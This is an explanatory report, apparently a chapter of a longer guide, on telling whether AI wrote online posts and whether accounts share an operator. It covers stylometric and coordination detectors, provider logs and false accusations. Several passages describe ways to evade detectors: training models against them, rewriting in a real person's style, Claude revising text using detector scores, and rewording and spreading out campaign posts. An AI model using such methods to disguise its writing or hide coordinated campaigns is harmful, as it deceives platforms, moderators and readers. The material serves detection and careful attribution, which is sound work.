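But a model can evade a detector without losing its style. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, compared a detector that looks at how predictable each word is with one that uses style embeddings and 100 examples of AI writing. These are the AUCs for separating AI-written Reddit comments from human ones:

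| Text | Word-probability detector | Style detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, first test | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Same models trained against the word-probability detector | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Same models trained against the style detector | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Original models, second test | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Rewritten by another model in a real person's style | 0.69 | 0.98 |

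An AUC of 0.35 is worse than guessing, so the first detector now tended to score the AI comments as more human than the real ones. The change barely affected the style detector, even when the training had targeted that detector directly. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that there is no general human style for a model to move towards, only the styles of individual people.

These results show that the text still looks like AI writing, but they don't show which AI wrote it. The style detector also worked when its examples came from different models, so much of what it recognised may be common to many models. If a second model rewrote the post, an investigator might correctly identify that model and learn nothing about the one that wrote the original.

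Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a system that rewrites AI text to imitate an individual person's style and avoid detection at the same time. It defeated every detector they tried, including style-based ones, when the detector had only one text to examine. The AI writing became recognisable again when detectors had more texts from the same source. Five texts were enough for blogs, but Reddit comments remained hard to detect in samples of up to 50.

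A larger sample helps because averaging removes chance variation but leaves any consistent difference in place. If scores follow a bell curve and the texts are independent, then:

AUC for N texts = Φ(d × √N ÷ √2)

Here d is the gap between the average AI and human scores, in standard deviations for a single text, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the rewriting has reduced the gap to just 0.2:

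| Texts averaged | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.84 |

The moderator's sixty posts from Harbourlight could therefore reveal a disguise that no single post would. But the formula overstates how much averaging helps with a real account, because a member who naturally writes a little like a chatbot does so in every post, and averaging won't remove that resemblance.

A model can also adjust its writing to a detector if it can see the detector's scores. When Maier and colleagues showed Claude a detector's scores for five of its imitations and let it revise them, all five scores moved towards "human" and two crossed the threshold.

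### Hiding the person or the operator

Disguise is easier than impersonation because a writer only has to change their own style, without matching someone else's. In Malik and Awan's tests, an AI rewrite hid most bloggers from LUAR even though it wasn't meant to disguise them.

Rewriting gives less protection against a model that recognises people from memory. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make their authors harder to identify while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 16.8% to 10.4% at naming Reddit users, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% at naming an author of a new research paper. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it named the author of 32 before the rewriting and of 27 or 28 afterwards. A rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps the subject, the opinions and the personal details, so a whistleblower who relies on one may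 still be identifiable.

The effect of rewriting on linking AI-run accounts is harder to judge, because a proper test would need accounts whose operators are known. Under the invented shares used earlier, two accounts with the same operator and model but different personas had a similarity of 50, and two with different operators had 40. If rewriting removed half of the operator's contribution, the moderator would have to tell 45 from 40, which is even harder than telling 50 from 40. Rewriting could also create false links between strangers who use the same rewriting service.

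An operator who rewrote both accounts' posts would probably remove a telltale phrase such as "the so-called water tests". If both accounts had also given the same wrong date for the council's last test, the rewritten posts would still contain that error.

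## What does style add to the other evidence about an account?

The moderator can consider more than an account's wording. Her forum's software records when each account joined and posted, which links it shared and which network address it used. If members pay a fee, there is also a payment record. The model's provider may have a log of the text the model generated for each customer. Some of this evidence can show that two accounts act together, and a little of it can show who runs them.

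### Finding accounts that act together

Coordination detection uses shared timing, links, wording or other behaviour to find accounts that act together. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that the method relies on ordinary users acting with some individuality, so a group of accounts that shows none looks suspicious. A program lists what each account did, connects accounts that did the same things, and looks for tightly connected groups.

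Busy accounts share many actions by chance, so the program has to allow for volume. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, a study of the messaging service Telegram, measure the tie between two accounts like this:

tie = c ÷ √(n₁ × n₂)

Here c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the two accounts' post counts. If Harbourlight's sixty posts and mk1974's forty contain 12 matching pairs, the tie is 12 ÷ √(60 × 40), or 0.24. Two news accounts with 600 and 400 posts and 30 matching pairs have a tie of only 0.06.

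A strong tie doesn't show that one operator runs both accounts. Members of a residents' group might agree to post the same link at noon. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that people also converge without any agreement, such as when they join a viral trend. The paper also cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control.

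The fox8 botnet of 2023 used ChatGPT to write posts that promoted cryptocurrency scams on Twitter. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne et al., 2026) studied 1,140 of its accounts. Each could look normal alone, but they followed one another, amplified one another's posts and behaved alike. The researchers turned each account's history into a string of symbols for posts, replies, reposts and pauses, then measured how much the string changed over time. The bots' pattern of actions changed about as much as people's, but the kind of content they posted changed more.

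Much coordination is still far cruder. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X, mostly commercial, and found that X had suspended 96.8% of them. The suspensions are some evidence that the accounts were identified correctly, although X may have used some of the same signals as the researchers.

### Operator clues on Moltbook

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, looked for hidden operators among 27,269 agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, over nine days. They found three kinds of link between accounts:

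| Signal | What they found | How it could arise without a common operator |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the same times | 160 pairs of agents | Unrelated agents on the same schedule |
| Similar names | 301 clusters, the largest with 141 numbered names | A popular name, or imitation |
| Identical posts | One message posted 2,411 times under 136 names | A standard text that many people have a reason to post |

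None of these signals proves a common operator by itself. For timing, Zhang and colleagues divided the day into ten-minute windows and calculated:

overlap = windows in which both agents were active ÷ windows in which either was active

They counted pairs with an overlap above 0.5, and the highest overlap was 61 ÷ 64, or 0.95. But two unrelated agents that each post exactly every four hours have a 1 in 24 chance of posting in the same ten-minute window, and if they do so once, they will do so every time.

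The repeated message is weaker evidence than it seems from the number of accounts that posted it. It was a short command for creating units of a crypto token called CLAW. Such commands have a fixed format, so 136 strangers who wanted the token could all have posted the same text. Zhang and colleagues treat the accounts as a single operation.

They also conclude that nearly one agent in seven belonged to a coordinated campaign, because 3,734 agents showed at least one signal. That goes too far. One of the signals is an agent replying to its own posts, which 1,183 agents did, and this doesn't link the agent to any other account.

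Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used a program to remove final numbers and common endings such as "bot" from the names of 22,020 agents, then grouped agents when three or more of the resulting names matched. This produced 1,448 groups containing 6,823 agents, or 31% of the total. The largest group, with 167 agents, used the name "coalition_node". Many strangers are unlikely to have independently chosen that name and numbered it in sequence, so one operator probably registered most of the group. But another group consisted of 125 agents called "Gpt", an obvious name for an AI agent that different operators could have chosen independently.

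Li's strongest case involves four accounts that a search for similar names would have missed: EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. They wrote 32% of the comments in the early data. When at least two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Common control is the most likely explanation. Independent programs watching the same feed could also comment seconds apart, but these accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a new post, and almost all their comments with a usable date fell on February 5.

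The text of the comments did not clearly show whether one operator ran all four accounts. Li measured how similar the comments were in content, with higher scores meaning more alike. Comments from the same account averaged 0.157 in this group, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts. Li concludes from the timing that one person controlled all four, but then describes their varied comments as evidence against a single operator. Comments from different accounts in the group averaged 0.160, so by this measure the four accounts were not distinct from one another. That would fit one program writing for all of them, but it would also fit four strangers' programs replying to whatever appeared. Distinguishing these explanations by text would require the same cross-account figure for unrelated accounts.

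Ownership records would be much better evidence. Li reports that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected, and that it showed about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million claimed agents, an average of 88 each. But Li also cites an investigation that found the exposed system let outsiders post as any agent, so a post under an agent's name may not have come from its registered owner.

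### AI-written campaigns on Telegram

A test with known answers is more informative than any of these inferences. Antonakaki and Ioannidis created one in October 2026 by adding invented campaigns to real Telegram data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The campaigns used groups of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave each fake channel the voice of a real one and wrote ten ordinary posts a day for it as cover. In most campaigns, each fake channel also published four posts a day promoting a fictional claim, for example that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys.

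The table shows how well five detectors separated fake channels from real ones, measured by AUC:

| What the detector compares | Easy case | AUC | Harder case | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | No use |
| Posting times | Channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
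| Similar wording | Reworded posts that name an invented organisation | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims with no distinctive name | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator with a language model can evade the detectors in the top three rows with almost no effort by generating a new version of each post, spreading the posts out, and leaving out the link.

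The detector in the bottom row uses embeddings that place posts with similar meanings close together, even when one is in English and the other in Russian. It found every campaign that published four posts a day, including those that mixed the two languages. It did much worse on quiet campaigns than you would expect from its AUC. With ten fake channels to find, an analyst who checked the ten channels it ranked most suspicious would have found one at most, because some real channels resembled each other more than the fake ones did.

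Similar meaning is evidence that accounts share a message, and style could add evidence that AI wrote their posts. A classifier based on short runs of characters separated Qwen's imitations of real channels from the channels' own posts with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.66 for separating the channels' older posts from their newer ones. An investigator might search for channels that promote the same claim and also appear to be AI-written. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test this combination, and it would also pick out honest channels that write with AI.

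### Why the simulated background misled

The team also built a simulation of Telegram in which Qwen wrote for 100 of the real channels, then added campaigns to it. The meaning-based detector had found this type of campaign perfectly in the real data, but its AUC fell to about 0.6 in the simulation. To catch 80% of the fake channels, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary ones.

The ordinary channels were the main problem. In a typical week, their median similarity score to one another was 0.14 in the real data and 6.1 in the simulation. They all reacted to the same news and one model wrote all their posts, so the whole simulated platform looked like a campaign. The fake channels also published about 45 cover posts a day in the simulation instead of 10, which made their campaign posts harder to notice.

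Anyone who tests a detector on simulated users should therefore first check that those users differ as much as real people do. For the same reason, a campaign on the moderator's forum will stand out less if many members write with the same assistant. The simulation probably exaggerates this effect, since real members use several models and many write without one.

### What model providers can see

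Only the company that runs a model can directly link a suspicious post to the customer account that generated it, by searching its logs for the post's text.

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) is a case study of a group of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, hid their location with VPNs (services that route traffic through another computer) and requested batches of short comments about US technology policy. One user described their social media accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI found the resulting text and cartoons on X. The case study mentions style only when it reports that the users' instructions asked for a colloquial tone, and it does not cite writing style as a reason for linking any accounts.

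The case study also connects this campaign to a second set of X accounts, which falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not establish the link from its logs and relied on public behaviour instead. Accounts in the second set reposted the campaign's material, and accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

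Requests that never appear in public can be even more revealing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users in another banned group who asked for code to automate logins across several platforms and had ChatGPT edit their work reports. A work report that listed the accounts its author runs would be far better evidence of a common operator than any resemblance between posts.

Logs have limits too. A provider logs only the use of its own models, and OpenAI noted in its 2025 and February 2026 reports, both titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that some operators use several models. An open-weight model on a private computer leaves no log with any provider. If another model rewords a post before it appears, searching the logs for the exact text will fail. A single customer may also be a company whose app serves thousands of people. Style may be the only lead in some of these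 cases, but it still has its usual weaknesses as evidence.

Style can also lead investigators to the wrong people. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that employees in the region wrote much of the centre's published material themselves, apparently without knowing who was behind the centre. Even a perfect stylometric analysis of that material would have identified those employees rather than the operators.

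### Combining the evidence

Bayes' theorem shows how much each kind of evidence adds. Take the platform of 10,000 accounts, where 4,500 of the 49,995,000 pairs share an operator. The prior odds for a random pair are about 1 to 11,109. Suppose a pair matches in style, with the ratio of 3.2 that allows for unrelated operators using the same model. The two accounts also post at the same times, with a ratio of 50. If the two signals are independent, then:

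odds = (1 ÷ 11,109) × 3.2 × 50 = 0.0144

That is a probability of about 1.4%. Now suppose the platform finds that the same payment card paid for both accounts, and that this is 10,000 times as probable with one operator as with two. The table shows what different combinations would give:

| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of a shared operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.009% |
| Style | 3.2 | 0.03% |
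| Timing | 50 | 0.4% |
| Style and timing | 160 | 1.4% |
| Payment record | 10,000 | 47% |
| Timing and payment record | 500,000 | 98% |
| All three | 1,600,000 | 99% |

The payment record provides most of the evidence. When the platform already has the payment record and the timing, adding style reduces the chance of a mistake from about 2.2% to 0.7%. That is a real gain, but the platform would probably reach the same decision without style.

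Style and timing support a stronger conclusion when there are other grounds for suspicion. If the moderator had put the chance that Harbourlight and mk1974 share an operator at 10%, the same ratio of 160 would raise it to about 95%.

### When signals share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent for pairs with one operator and for pairs with two. If they aren't, the moderator needs the style ratio among pairs whose timing already matches:

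combined ratio = timing ratio × [P(style match | timing match, one operator) ÷ P(style match | timing match, two operators)]

Suppose many operators use the same commercial software, which posts on a fixed schedule and comes with a particular model. Accounts run by two strangers who use it will often match in both timing and style. The ratio of 3.2 came from dividing 80% by 24.7%, the share of all unrelated pairs that match in style, but that share might be 60% among unrelated pairs that match in timing. The style ratio is then 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, and the combined ratio is 67 instead of 160. For the random pair on the large platform, the probability falls from 1.4% to 0.6%.

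Other signals can share a cause in the same way. Accounts that use one hosting service may have the same network address, software and schedule. If the moderator counted these as three separate matches, she would be counting the choice of host three times. A payment record is valuable partly because it usually has little to do with the style or timing of the posts.

### False accusations

Detectors wrongly flag some communities more often than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in a quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged 17% of real channels on average. The rate was 29% for channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% for those aligned with Iran, but 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels and zero for Israeli ones. The wording-based detector, however, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Israel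 and Iran. That sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that a detector can single out a community whose members repeat the same sources.

People persuaded by a campaign may also be mistaken for part of it. In the simulation, some ordinary channels repeated a campaign's claim after seeing it, and the detector flagged many of them. On the moderator's forum, a member who believed Harbourlight and repeated its claims could look like a third account run by the same operator.

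Poor comparisons can hide these errors. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that detectors look too accurate when tests compare bots with randomly chosen users. It recommends comparing bots with harmless users who post just as often.

An accusation can do harm before anyone has checked it. *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (De Vignemont, 2026) describes the case of Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born Canadian novelist. In September 2026, an anonymous X account said that AI had written almost all of Orélien's first novel, and posted screenshots from the detector Pangram. Newsrooms tried other detectors and got conflicting results. Within days, the Goncourt Academy removed the book from the shortlist for France's most prestigious literary prize. Orélien denies the accusation. Pangram estimates that it wrongly flags about one text in 10,000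 overall, but that figure can't show how Orélien wrote this book. The dispute is about AI use rather than account linking, which usually has far higher error rates.

Names on a website can also mislead investigators. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that some researchers say the institute falsely claimed them as affiliates. Anyone who assumed that all the experts it listed took part in the campaign would have accused these researchers unfairly.

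### How to word a finding

A finding should name the thing that the evidence identifies, whether that is a model, a persona, a campaign, a customer account or an operator:

| Evidence | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Most posts on both accounts resemble Claude's writing | "Claude, or a model that writes like it, probably wrote most of these posts." | "The same AI agent runs both accounts." |
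| Both accounts have the same unusual character and catchphrases | "The accounts may use the same persona or related instructions." | "One person wrote both sets of instructions." |
| Both accounts repeatedly post the same claims within minutes of each other | "The accounts appear to act together." | "The accounts have one operator." |
| A provider's log contains the posts from both accounts under one customer | "One customer account generated the posts." | "This person ran both accounts." |

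OpenAI's June case study is a good example to follow. OpenAI wrote that the users "likely originated in China" and that it could not establish which institution they worked for. An X account in the campaign had shared images from an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection" between the two.

The moderator should also say what else could explain a match and give a probability only if she can defend the figures behind it. Suppose she has found that Harbourlight and mk1974 both sound like Claude, often post within minutes of each other and give the same wrong date for the council's last test. She could write:

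"Claude, or a model that writes like it, probably wrote most of the posts on both accounts. The timing of the posts and a shared factual error suggest that the accounts are coordinated or draw on the same source. We do not know whether they have the same operator."

If Anthropic then confirmed that one customer had generated both sets of posts, she could replace the last sentence with "One customer account generated the posts on both accounts." She would still need to find out whether that customer was one person, a group or a company that provides the model to others.
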